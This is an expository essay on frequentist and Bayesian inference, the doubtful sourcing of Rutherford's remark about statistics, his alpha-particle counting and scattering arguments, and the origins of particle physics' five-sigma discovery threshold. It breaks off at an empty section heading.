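# Frequentist and Bayesian Statistics, Their Misuse in Experimental Science, and Rutherford's Remark

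## What do frequentist and Bayesian methods each calculate?

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions from data that chance has partly shaped. Its two main families of methods are frequentist and Bayesian. Frequentist methods treat probability as a long-run frequency. The probability of heads, for example, is the share of heads that a coin would give over very many tosses. Bayesian methods, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, also use probability for degrees of belief, so a scientist can speak of the probability that a theory is true. Psychology has relied mostly on frequentist methods, and many of its published findings did not recur when other researchers repeated the experiments.

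The physicist Ernest Rutherford (1871–1937), whose experiments revealed the atomic nucleus, is said to have remarked that an experiment that needs statistics should have been a better experiment. Following that advice would mean using neither frequentist nor Bayesian methods. Parapsychology is a hard test for both the advice and the methods. It studies supposed abilities such as telepathy and precognition, collectively called psi. Most scientists think psi probably does not exist, yet psi experiments have repeatedly produced results that pass the usual statistical tests.

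An invented psi experiment illustrates what the two methods calculate. Someone guesses 100 times which of two boxes holds a coin and gets 60 right.

### The p-value

A frequentist starts from the null hypothesis, which is that there is no effect. Here, that means the guesser has a probability of one half of getting each guess right. The expected score over 100 guesses is then 50, with a standard deviation, or sigma, of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 60 hits is two sigma above expectation.

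The exact probability takes one more step. A hundred guesses can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns of hits and misses, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Dividing the number of patterns with exactly 60 hits by that total gives

$$P(60 \text{ hits} \mid \text{chance}) = \binom{100}{60} \Big/ 2^{100} = 0.0108$$

This is a low probability, but every exact score has a low probability. Even an ordinary score of 50 turns up only 8% of the time. So frequentists add the probabilities of all the scores at least as high as the one observed, from 60 to 100. The sum, 0.028, is the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

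The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher did more than anyone to make such tests standard. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a chapter reprinted from a 1935 book, Fisher (1956) explained why a p-value includes the probability of results better than the one observed. A lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so luck alone gives a perfect sorting 1 time in 70. It gives three right and one wrong in each group 16 times in 70. Fisher then imagined the two frequencies swapped, so that three right was rarer than four. Three right would still prove nothing, because guessers would often do better. The p-value for three right therefore adds the real frequencies of both results, which gives 17 in 70, or 24%.

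The coin guesser's p-value of 0.028 is one-sided, because it counts only high scores. An experimenter who would have found 40 hits as interesting as 60 (being reliably wrong also takes some information about the coin) should count both tails, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057. A significance test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a set level, often 0.05. At that level, the same 60 hits are significant in the one-sided test but not in the two-sided test. Both calculations also assume the experimenter planned from the start to stop at 100 guesses.

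### Evidence or error rate

Fisher read the p-value as a measure of evidence, with smaller values giving stronger grounds for disbelieving the null hypothesis. He called 5% a usual and convenient significance level, but was willing to use 2% or 1%. He considered a phenomenon demonstrable when experimenters know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result, and he did not think that a single significant result established anything.

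In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could give valuable evidence about the truth of one particular hypothesis. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that, if always followed, would keep mistakes acceptably rare over many tests.

A rule of this kind can mistakenly reject a true null hypothesis or accept a false one. The rate at which it rejects true null hypotheses is its false positive rate, also called the Type I error rate or α. Its power is the probability that it avoids the second error by detecting an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to a court convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. Investigators can use mathematics to control each risk, but they have to decide for themselves how to balance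 the two.

For the guesser, the rule might be to reject chance at 59 hits or more. This is the lowest cut-off that keeps the one-sided false positive rate under 5% (the rate is 4.4% at 59 and 6.7% at 58). Power depends on the alternative. If the guesser's true hit rate is 55%, the experiment would detect the ability only 24% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would take a little over 600 guesses. The p-value doesn't measure power, because its calculation involves no alternative.

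Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, 60 hits and 75 hits lead to the same action with the same stated error rate. For Fisher they differ enormously, because the p-value for 75 hits is below one in three million. Fisher also rejected the idea of a second kind of error. He wrote in a 1935 letter to *Nature*, reprinted in Inman (1994), *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests*, that only people who misunderstand significance tests commit it. He argued that a test can discredit a hypothesis but never establish one, so nobody should "accept" the null hypothesis.

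Researchers commonly mix two frequentist approaches. They fix a significance level of 0.05 in advance and discuss power, as Neyman and Pearson would, then report the exact p-value as the strength of their evidence, as Fisher would. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*, call the result an "anonymous hybrid" that neither side would have approved. This mixture does harm when someone reads a p-value of 0.028 as an error rate of 2.8%. The error rate is a property of the decision rule and is chosen by the experimenter before collecting data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data and changes with every repetition.

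Science News' *How the strange idea of 'statistical significance' was born* traces the mixture to psychology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s, whose writers wanted one objective procedure and did not mention that their sources disagreed. About half of the medical, biological and psychological researchers in surveys still wrongly take a non-significant result to mean that there was no effect, an inference that would be badly wrong with a power of 24%.

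### Confidence intervals

A test assesses one value of the hit rate, while a confidence interval gives a range of values. For 60 hits in 100, the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from 49.7% to 69.7%. This interval just includes 50%, consistent with a two-sided p-value just above 0.05.

The 95% means that a statistician who keeps calculating intervals this way, on any mixture of problems, will be right about 95% of the time. Neyman, who introduced the confidence interval in the 1930s, ruled out saying that the true hit rate has a 95% probability of lying between 49.7% and 69.7%, because in his theory the true rate is a fixed number that either lies in that range or doesn't.

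For interval estimates, the disagreement between the schools often has little practical effect. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, points out that all three endorsed the same 95% interval for the average of normally distributed measurements and disagreed only about its meaning. A Bayesian who starts by treating every hit rate as equally likely gets a range of roughly 50% to 69% for the guesser, and may say that the true rate probably lies inside it. In testing, however, the two schools calculate different numbers.

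### The Bayesian calculation

A Bayesian needs two ingredients. The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis, or to each possible effect size, before the data are seen. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually observed. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data have been taken into account. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1:

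$$\frac{P(\text{effect} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{chance} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{chance})} \times \frac{P(\text{effect})}{P(\text{chance})}$$

The left side is the posterior odds and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. It is the factor by which the data should change the odds, whatever the prior odds were.

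The likelihood of chance, already calculated, is 0.0108. The likelihood of "an effect" is harder to calculate because the probability of 60 hits depends on how much ability the guesser has, and the hypothesis "the guesser has some ability" doesn't specify an amount.

Suppose the alternative is a hit rate of exactly 55%. Each hit is then 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as probable as under chance, and each miss 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as probable. With 60 hits and 40 misses,

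$$1.1^{60} \times 0.9^{40} = 304.5 \times 0.01478 = 4.5$$

The Bayes factor is about 4.5 against chance.

Now suppose that the alternative leaves the hit rate open and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The likelihood becomes an average over all those values. Someone who knows nothing about the hit rate in this sense should expect each of the 101 possible scores, from 0 to 100, equally often, so the average works out at 1/101:

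$$\int_0^1 \binom{100}{60}\, r^{60}(1-r)^{40}\, dr = \frac{1}{101} = 0.0099$$

Dividing 0.0108 by 0.0099 gives a Bayes factor of about 1.1 in favour of chance. The same 60 hits that looked like moderate evidence for an ability are now very slight evidence against one, because the open alternative spreads its probability over scores such as 15 and 90 and so assigns little to 60. A hit rate of 60% fits the data best and would give a Bayes factor of 7.5 against chance, the highest any alternative can reach. But an experimenter who picks 60% after seeing 60 hits has fitted the hypothesis to the data.

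Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, built a general system of tests on this kind of calculation. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, complained that the usual cut-off was a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error". His own method, developed most fully in *Theory of Probability* (first edition 1939), puts half of the prior probability on the exact value specified by the null hypothesis and spreads the other half over the possible alternatives. Data can therefore support the null hypothesis, which is never possible in Fisher's tests. Exactly 50 hits in 100 would give a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of chance over the open alternative.

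Jeffreys also objected to including the tail in the p-value. Of the guesser's 0.028, only 0.011 comes from the score that occurred. The rest comes from scores of 61 and above, which nobody observed, and Jeffreys saw no reason why those should count against a hypothesis.

The standard worry about Bayesian methods is where the prior comes from. Known facts sometimes supply a good one, though not for a hypothesis such as telepathy. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes a calculation that the geneticist Haldane published in 1932, before Jeffreys's tests. Haldane wanted to know whether two genes of a primrose lay on different chromosomes, in which case half of the seedlings from a cross should show a new combination of the genes. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie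 on different ones with probability 11/12. In his illustration, 160 of 400 seedlings showed the new combination, which lowered the probability that the genes lay on different chromosomes from 11/12 to about 3%.

### Why a p-value is not the probability of the null hypothesis

The guesser's p-value of 0.028 is the probability of such a high score if only chance were at work. The most common misreading is that it leaves a 2.8% probability that the score was luck. Calculating the probability that the score was luck requires a prior and an alternative hypothesis. The table applies Bayes' theorem to the same 60 hits from three starting points.

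| Prior probability of chance | Posterior if the alternative is exactly 55% | Posterior if the alternative is any hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 52% |
| 90% | 67% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The one-sided p-value is 0.028 in all six cases. The reader most open to psi, who starts at even odds and considers the 55% alternative, should still give chance an 18% probability.

This gap also appears outside guessing experiments. Berger simulated long series of tests in which half of the null hypotheses were true. Among the tests with a p-value near 0.05, at least 22% of the null hypotheses were true, and typically more than half. He also calculated what the founders would each report from ten measurements whose average lies 2.3 standard errors from the null value. Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021. Neyman would report the error rate fixed beforehand, 0.05, and would report the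 same rate if the average were 2.9 standard errors away. Jeffreys would report a 28% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Real experiments show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (2011), Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for 855 published tests, using a standard prior. The p-values and Bayes factors nearly always agreed on which hypothesis the data favoured. But 70% of the results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 had Bayes factors below 3, which Jeffreys thought worth no more than a bare mention. That percentage depends on the prior, so it does not measure how many findings were false, but it suggests that results just under 0.05 are weaker evidence than many researchers think.

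### Chance, apparatus and choices

All of these calculations address one way researchers can mislead themselves, which is by mistaking luck for an effect. They address it only if the hypotheses describe the experiment that actually took place.

The apparatus may not match the description. In Fisher's own example, every cup with the milk in first also has sugar in it, and no other cup does. A lady who couldn't taste the order of pouring could still separate the two groups without a mistake. She would only have to guess which group was which, so she would get a perfect score half the time instead of once in 70. Similarly, suppose the device that hides the coin picks the left box 60% of the time, and the guesser always says left. The guesser will get about 60 hits in 100 without any psi. This is a systematic error, a bias in apparatus or procedure that does not shrink as more data are collected.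 More data only make the evidence for psi look stronger. At 600 hits in 1,000, the score is more than six sigma above expectation, and the Bayes factor for a 55% hit rate over chance has grown from 4.5 to about 3.4 million. It is correct to reject chance on either calculation, but wrong to conclude that the guesser is psychic.

The researcher's own choices can also make results misleading, even when the equipment works properly. An experimenter can choose the one-sided test after seeing a high score, pick the alternative hypothesis that best fits the data, or leave out the sessions that went badly. Fisher warned that leaving out unsuccessful results would remove the basis for the calculation, and this applies equally to a Bayes factor. If twenty people with no ability at all each make 100 guesses, the probability that at least one of them scores 60 or more is about 44%. If a report mentions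 only that person's score, its conclusion can be false even when its p-value and Bayes factor are calculated correctly.

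## Did Rutherford say it, and how did Rutherford treat chance?

The usual wording of Rutherford's remark is the title of a note by the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2019), *If your experiment needs statistics, you ought to have done a better experiment*. The earliest printing that O'Toole located is in the proceedings of a US Army conference on the design of experiments, published in August 1962. The Oxford mathematician John Hammersley spoke at the conference in October 1961, 24 years after Rutherford's death in October 1937. He called the sentence "Lord Rutherford's dictum" and gave no source. Dictionaries of quotations usually cite 1967, the date of Norman Bailey's textbook *The Mathematical Approach to Biology and Medicine*, which Wikiquote's entry *Ernest Rutherford* cites as the source of the remark.

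An older story has much the same point. John Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, reports that the physicist Patrick Blackett told it in a memorial lecture in November 1954. In it, a research student brought Rutherford some results and began an elaborate discussion of their probable significance using error theory. Rutherford told the student to "forget about the theory of errors" and do the experiment again. Blackett had worked under Rutherford at Cambridge from 1921 to 1933, so he was well placed to hear such stories, but he said he did not know where this one came from.

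Blackett's version is also narrower than Hammersley's. The theory of errors deals with the scatter of repeated measurements, and the advice was to one student about one set of results. Hammersley's sentence covers any experiment that needs statistics. If the 1954 story is the origin of the 1961 sentence, somebody turned a reply to a student into a general rule. That is plausible, but no known document connects the two.

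Other wordings have even less support. In *Also from E.Rutherford*, a 1998 mailing-list message, Kevin dates one version to 1930 without giving a source and calls the statement "arguable". Today in Science History lists another, about results that need a statistician, as unauthenticated. Rutherford also liked to joke about other people's subjects. Blackett's lecture is the source for Rutherford's supposed division of all science into physics and stamp collecting. Even an accurate report of the words might therefore not show how seriously he meant them.

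### What Hammersley used it for

Hammersley's subject was Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to solve mathematical problems. For example, to estimate the area under a quarter circle of radius 1, one can scatter 10,000 random points over the square that just contains it. The share of points that land under the curve estimates the area. The true area is 0.785, and the estimate will typically be off by about 0.004.

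Adding points reduces the error slowly. Hammersley and Morton pointed out in *A new Monte Carlo technique* that reducing the standard error by a factor of k through repetition takes k² times the labour, so one more decimal place would take a million points instead of 10,000. Using some exact mathematics takes less work. If the mathematician picks only the horizontal position at random and calculates the height of the curve there exactly, the typical error with 10,000 points falls to about 0.0022. Scattering points would take about 34,000 of them to match that. Integrating the curve gives π/4 without random numbers.

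Hammersley recommended this progression, calling good Monte Carlo work "self-liquidating" because mathematicians should take every chance to replace some or all of the sampling with exact analysis. The advice suits a problem with a fixed answer, where the mathematician introduced the randomness and can remove it. Rutherford spent much of his career on radioactive decay, whose randomness nobody can remove.

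### Counting alpha particles

Some radioactive atoms emit alpha particles, which are helium nuclei. A steady source emits nearly the same number of them in each long period, but the number in any few seconds varies widely. Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman (1910), in *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles*, asked whether these variations were what chance alone would produce. Alternatively, they thought, one emission might set off the disintegration of neighbouring atoms, so that particles would come in bursts.

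The Austrian physicist Egon von Schweidler had worked out in 1905 how large random fluctuations should be. If a source emits an average of N particles a second, the number emitted in t seconds should typically differ from its mean by √(Nt). Several physicists had confirmed this indirectly by balancing the electric currents from two sources against each other, but counting single particles allowed a more direct test.

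Rutherford and Hans Geiger first tried to record the particles electrically, by photographing an electrometer's movements on a revolving film. Recording enough particles that way proved tedious, so they counted by eye instead. They put a small disk coated with polonium inside an evacuated tube with a zinc sulphide screen at one end. Each particle that struck the screen made a faint flash, or scintillation. An observer watched about one square millimetre of the screen through a microscope and closed an electric circuit by hand at every flash, which marked a moving tape. A clock marked the same tape every half minute.

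The observer counted for three to five minutes, rested for several minutes and started again. Polonium decays, so the experimenters moved the disk a little closer to the screen each day to keep the average rate steady. After five days they had 10,097 particles. They divided the tape, which covered about five and a half hours of counting, into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds and found an average of 3.87 particles per interval.

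A faulty screen would not necessarily have spoiled the test. If it randomly failed to flash for some particles, the remaining flashes would still be random, only fewer. Rutherford and Geiger thought the main danger was that the observer would miss some flashes.

### Bateman's derivation

To know what chance would produce, they needed the probability of seeing 0, 1, 2 or more particles in an interval. The mathematician Harry Bateman worked it out. He let λdt be the probability that a particle hits the screen in a very short time dt, and Wₙ(t) the probability that exactly n particles hit it in a time t.

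There are two ways to have n + 1 hits by the time t + dt. Either all n + 1 came before t and none came in the extra moment, or n came before t and one came in the extra moment. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$W_{n+1}(t+dt) = (1-\lambda\,dt)\,W_{n+1}(t) + \lambda\,dt\,W_n(t)$$

Subtracting Wₙ₊₁(t) from both sides and dividing by dt turns this into a differential equation:

$$\frac{dW_{n+1}}{dt} = \lambda\,(W_n - W_{n+1})$$

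For no hits at all there is only one way, which is for nothing to happen in either period, so dW₀/dt = −λW₀. At time zero there have certainly been no hits, and the solution is W₀ = e^(−λt). Bateman then solved the other equations in order. Multiplying the equation for W₁ by e^(λt) gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_1 e^{\lambda t}\right) = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_1 = \lambda t\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

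The same step for two hits gives W₂ = ½(λt)²e^(−λt), and each further step adds another factor of λt and divides by the next whole number. If x = λt is the average number of hits per interval, the general result is

$$W_n = \frac{x^n}{n!}\,e^{-x}$$

Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution, after the French mathematician who published it in the 1830s. The formula holds only if λ stays the same however many particles have just arrived. If one emission set off others, λ would rise after each arrival.

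With x = 3.87, the probability of exactly three particles is 0.201, so 525 of the 2,608 intervals should contain three particles, and 525 did. Rutherford and Geiger plotted the observed numbers against the theoretical curve, judged the two to be "in excellent accord", and concluded that the particles are emitted at random.

### Snow's test

They did not calculate how good the agreement was, although Karl Pearson, Egon's father, had published a method for doing so, the chi-squared test, in 1900. E. C. Snow applied it to their counts in *Note on the Paper by Prof. E. Rutherford, F.R.S., and H. Geiger* (1911). For each possible number of particles, the test takes the difference between the observed and expected number of intervals, squares it and divides by the expected number. The sum of these terms is chi-squared. The table shows the calculation, reworked from Snow's figures.

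| Particles in 7.5 seconds | Intervals observed | Intervals expected | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 54 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 203 | 210 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 383 | 407 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 525 | 525 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 532 | 508 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 408 | 394 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 273 | 254 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 139 | 140 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 45 | 68 | 7.78 |
| 9 | 27 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 10 or more | 16 | 21 | 1.19 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 13.98. Snow gave the p-value as 0.173, meaning that random emission would produce a worse fit about one time in six, and called the fit fair. More than half the total comes from the intervals with eight particles, where (45 − 68)²/68 = 7.78.

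This calculation needs two corrections, neither of which changes the conclusion. First, the expected numbers depend on the average of 3.87, which came from the same data, and this makes them closer to the observed numbers. Fisher showed in the 1920s that the test must allow for this by using one fewer degree of freedom, here nine instead of ten, which lowers the p-value to about 0.12. Second, the last expected number is too high, because Bateman's formula gives about 17 intervals with ten or more particles, not 21. Using the formula's values throughout reduces chi-squared to about 12.9 and brings the p-value back to about 0.17.

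The number of eight-particle intervals is almost three sigma below expectation, which would be more suspicious if someone had predicted a problem there. Nobody had, and with eleven groups to choose from, the chance that at least one would be this far from expectation is roughly 5%.

The test also showed the limits of judging by eye. Rutherford and Geiger had repeated their analysis with 15-second intervals and thought the agreement was worse. Snow found it was better, with a p-value of 0.31. (That figure is only approximate, since their 15-second table used each stretch of tape twice, but this would tend to make the fit look worse than it was.)

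### How well did the counts test triggering?

Chi-squared measures any kind of mismatch, but triggering would produce bursts, with too many empty intervals and too many crowded ones. The variance of the counts would then exceed their mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. The variance of the 2,608 counts is about 3.7, slightly below the mean of 3.87. Only 88 intervals had eight or more particles, against about 114 expected. This is the largest discrepancy in the table, and triggering would have produced an excess instead. An observer who sometimes missed one of two nearly simultaneous flashes would cause a shortfall like this, though at 1.6 sigma the low variance could easily be due to chance.

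This is weaker evidence against triggering than it seems, because the observer saw only a small part of the screen. If the polonium was one centimetre away, a square millimetre would catch about one in 1,250 of the particles emitted in all directions. If every emission immediately triggered one more, the second particle would nearly always miss that area, and the variance of the counts would rise by less than 0.1%. Chance alone makes the measured variance uncertain by nearly 3%. At that distance, only bursts of around 70 particles or more would have raised the variance by two sigma.

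The experiment had very little power to detect mild triggering. Rutherford and colleagues were justified in writing that they had no evidence of more variation than a random distribution would give. Their stronger conclusion, that the particles are emitted at random, was correct, but these counts alone could not have established it.

### Large deflections

Rutherford's most famous discovery also depended on an argument from probability. Most alpha particles that pass through thin metal foil change direction only slightly, but Geiger and Ernest Marsden had found that about 1 in 20,000 turned through an average of 90° in a gold foil 0.00004 cm thick. J. J. Thomson had proposed that positive charge fills the whole atom. If so, no single atom could deflect a particle very far, and a large deflection would have to be the sum of many small ones.

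Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, argued that this was far too improbable. Small deflections in random directions mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of atoms that the particle passes. The probability that the total exceeds an angle φ is

$$p_1 = e^{-\varphi^2/\theta^2}$$

where θ is the average total deflection for that foil. This falls extremely fast as the angle grows. In one of Geiger's measurements, on gold about four times as thick, half of the particles came out more than about 2° off course. If small deflections were responsible, the formula would put the chance of exceeding 10° at 1 in 34 million. For 90° it would be 1 in 2²⁰²⁵, a number with 610 digits. The formula is only an approximation at such large angles, but no reasonable adjustment could bring that anywhere near 1 in 20,000.

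Rutherford proposed instead that the atom's central charge occupies a very small volume. A particle that happens to pass close to it can turn sharply in a single encounter. For a thin foil, the fraction deflected by more than φ is then proportional to cot²(φ/2), which falls by a factor of only about 3,300 as φ increases from 2° to 90°. If, as Rutherford estimated, single encounters sent 46% of the particles beyond 2° in the thicker foil, this rule predicts about 1 in 30,000 beyond 90° in the thinner one. This calculation is rough because the particles' speeds differed, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

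He also used probability to rule out combinations of large deflections. If one large deflection has a probability of 1 in 1,000, two in succession have a probability of 1 in a million, so he could ignore such pairs in a thin foil. In UEFAP's *The Jubilee of the Atomic Nucleus*, a colleague recalls the same reasoning, that the wide-angle scattering "could hardly be the cumulation of a number of small effects".

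This argument compares the probability of the same observations under two rival theories, as a Bayes factor does. Rutherford calculated neither a Bayes factor nor a p-value, and neither would have added anything, because the two probabilities differed by hundreds of powers of ten.

### What follows about Rutherford's attitude

Physics Today's *Using statistics to catch cheats and criminals* (2013) accepts the remark as genuine and finds it puzzling from someone whose great discovery came from laboriously counting particles. The remark is less puzzling if "statistics" means formal analysis of uncertain results. Rutherford used probability to describe how atoms behave, but in these two papers he judged by eye whether the data fitted the theory. In 1911, for example, he compared the particles reflected from eight metals using a ratio that should have been constant under his theory. It ranged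 from 208 to 250, and he called the agreement "reasonably good" without doing a statistical test.

According to another story, Rutherford sat in on lectures on probability by Horace Lamb, the professor of mathematics at Manchester, to improve his analysis of alpha-particle deflections. The story fits his interests at the time, but it often circulates without a source, so it is weaker evidence than the papers. The papers alone show that he thought chance was worth a physicist's attention. He and Geiger recommended their counts for testing the laws of probability on a spontaneous physical process.

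He may still have said something like the remark. Someone could value the mathematics of radioactive decay and also lose patience with a student for using error theory to rescue a poor measurement. But the evidence for the remark is an anecdote of unknown origin from 1954 and an unsourced quotation from 1961. Neither shows that Rutherford rejected statistics in general, or that he had any view about fields such as psychology, where a better instrument often can't remove the variation between people.

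## How have experimental scientists regarded formal statistics?

Experimental sciences have differed in how they use formal statistics, and much of the difference comes from the data each had to work with. Agricultural researchers adopted significance tests before psychologists did, because they could not make the soil in a plot uniform. Psychologists worked without the tests for decades, then made them standard between about 1940 and 1955. Particle physicists, whose discipline grew out of experiments like Rutherford's, now demand stronger statistical evidence for a discovery than almost any other scientists.

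### Physics before five sigma

Physicists estimated errors long before they tested for significance. Early in the nineteenth century, Adrien-Marie Legendre and Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the method of least squares, which combines conflicting measurements into a single best value. Gauss's theory of errors also gives the likely size of the error in that value. Physicists who make such an estimate assume that the quantity exists and try to find out how large it is. Robert Millikan, for example, reported the charge of the electron in 1913 as 4.774 ± 0.009 (in units of 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units). The modern value is 4.803. The difference is more than three times his stated error, mainly because he used too low a figure for the viscosity of air, which measuring more oil drops would not have corrected.

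Discoveries often needed no calculation. Lyons (2012), in *Discovery or fluke*, recalls that in the decades after the Second World War physicists often announced new particles on the strength of one or a few photographs from a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. A single picture could be enough if no known particle could have left the tracks. The discovery of the J/ψ meson in 1974 was clear within hours because its production rate in an electron–positron collider rose so steeply at one energy. The search for the Higgs boson, the last particle missing from the Standard Model of particle physics, was much harder because the ratio of signal to background was about one to ten billion.

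In *Shifting Standards*, the former physicist Allan Franklin found no fixed standard of proof in the early 1960s, then a progression through three and four sigma to five. *On the Five Sigma Standard in Particle Physics* (Staley, 2013) gives details. The physicists who discovered the eta meson in 1961 reported only the number of events they expected from background, the number they observed, and a histogram with a clear peak. Five sigma became established in the mid-1990s with the top quark. The CDF collaboration at Fermilab first found a 2.8-sigma effect and deliberately claimed only "evidence". With more data, CDF and its rival D0 both reached five sigma and claimed "observation". Franklin found that the same usage became standard in *Physical Review Letters* and *Physics Letters* over the next two decades.

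### Rosenfeld's histograms

Five sigma corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. Physicists usually calculate the p-value first, from expected counts or simulations, and then convert it to sigma.

The main argument for such a strict threshold goes back to 1968. Physicists were then looking for short-lived particles as bumps in histograms of mass, and many of the bumps they announced later disappeared. Arthur Rosenfeld, a physicist at Berkeley, estimated how many chances the whole field had to be fooled. As Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, recount, he put the number at 100,000 or more potential bumps a year. Multiplying that by the one-sided p-values gives the number of false alarms that chance alone should produce:

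| Size of bump | Probability in one place | Expected among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 1 in 740 | 135 a year |
| 4 sigma | 1 in 32,000 | 3 a year |
| 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 35 years |

Rosenfeld added that a bump of two or three sigma can easily grow to four or five if the experimenter chooses the cuts and bins after seeing it, and that "all it takes is a little enthusiasm". His colleague G. Lynch had written a program called GAME to show how hard it was to judge bumps by eye. It hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones drawn from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own.

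*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) quotes Rosenfeld's advice that theorists should wait for nearly five sigma. Rosenfeld did not propose this as a condition for publishing. He said that a group that had spent a year and perhaps a million dollars should "go ahead and publish", but realize that a smaller bump called for a repeat of the experiment. Cousins thinks the threshold probably also served to guard against mistakes in modelling the detector, which physicists later blamed for many of the false particles.

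### Correcting for the search

Physicists can now calculate part of what Rosenfeld had to guess. The local p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a bump at least as large at the place where it appeared. The global p-value is the probability that background alone would produce a bump at least that significant anywhere in the range searched. If a search covers 100 independent places, the chance of at least one three-sigma bump is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, although the local p-value of such a bump is only 0.135%. Physicists call this increase the look-elsewhere effect.

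Real searches scan a continuous range of masses, so there is no obvious number of places to count. One solution is to simulate the experiment many times with no new particle in it, run the full search on each simulation, and see how often the largest bump matches the real one. At five sigma this would take about ten million simulations. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells found a shortcut based on earlier work by the statistician Robert Davies. They simulate the search about a hundred times and count how often the significance curve rises through a low threshold. Theory then gives the rate at any higher threshold. For a search with one unknown mass, the ratio of the global to the local p-value is approximately

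$$1 + \mathcal{N}\sqrt{\pi/2}\;Z$$

where Z is the local significance in sigma and 𝒩 is the effective number of independent regions. In Gross and Vitells's example 𝒩 was 5.58. The formula then multiplies the p-value by 22 at three sigma and by 36 at five sigma. Both factors are well above 5.58, because the search also picks the best position for the bump within each region. A local significance of five sigma would fall to about 4.3 sigma.

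The correction depends on how broadly "elsewhere" is defined. A graduate student might count the masses in one analysis, and the head of a laboratory might count every search done there. ATLAS and CMS, the two teams that discovered the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2012, made different choices. ATLAS's local significance fell from 5.9 sigma to 5.1 sigma after correction for masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). CMS had a local significance of 5.0 sigma, and Staley notes that the wider of its two search ranges was one-fourteenth as wide as ATLAS's. He doubts that the detectors differed that much in what they could find.

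Physicists conventionally apply the five-sigma rule to the local significance. The strict threshold is then supposed to allow for both the range of masses scanned and all the other searches that nobody has counted. Grosso and colleagues argue for applying the rule to the global significance instead, because physicists can calculate the correction for the masses scanned and should keep the extra margin for what they can't calculate.

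### One threshold for every search

The look-elsewhere argument doesn't justify the same threshold for every experiment. Some experiments measure a single number and have nowhere else to look. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, suggested varying the requirement with the plausibility of the effect, the number of places searched, the impact of a claim and the risk of systematic error. These are four of his suggestions, which he offered to start a discussion:

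| Claim | Main considerations | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Single production of top quarks | The Standard Model predicted it, and the quark's mass was known | 3 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Widely expected, but of unknown mass | 5 sigma |
| Supersymmetric particles | Speculative, with many particles and decays to search for | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Would contradict a very well-tested theory | More than 8 sigma |

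Judging results by their prior plausibility is Bayesian reasoning, even though the thresholds are frequentist. Lyons calls this a "subconscious Bayes' factor", though he describes the effect of the prior odds.

Higher thresholds are less useful against systematic error. If systematic uncertainty dominates an experiment and the physicists have underestimated it by a factor of two, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is 0.006 instead of 0.0000003. Staley mentions a 6.2-sigma claim from 2004 that physicists later judged to be wrong, the discovery of a pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks. Franklin found a mistaken result at 20 sigma. The report of neutrinos travelling faster than light came from a faulty cable connection, and no threshold, however high, would correct for a delay that nobody had included in the calculation. Lyons accepts this and would rather allow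 directly for uncertain systematics than set a higher threshold for everybody.

He also suggests that physicists could just report their p-values. In a related complaint, CERN Courier calls it unreasonable to count 5.1 sigma as a discovery but not 4.9 sigma.

### The Higgs exchange

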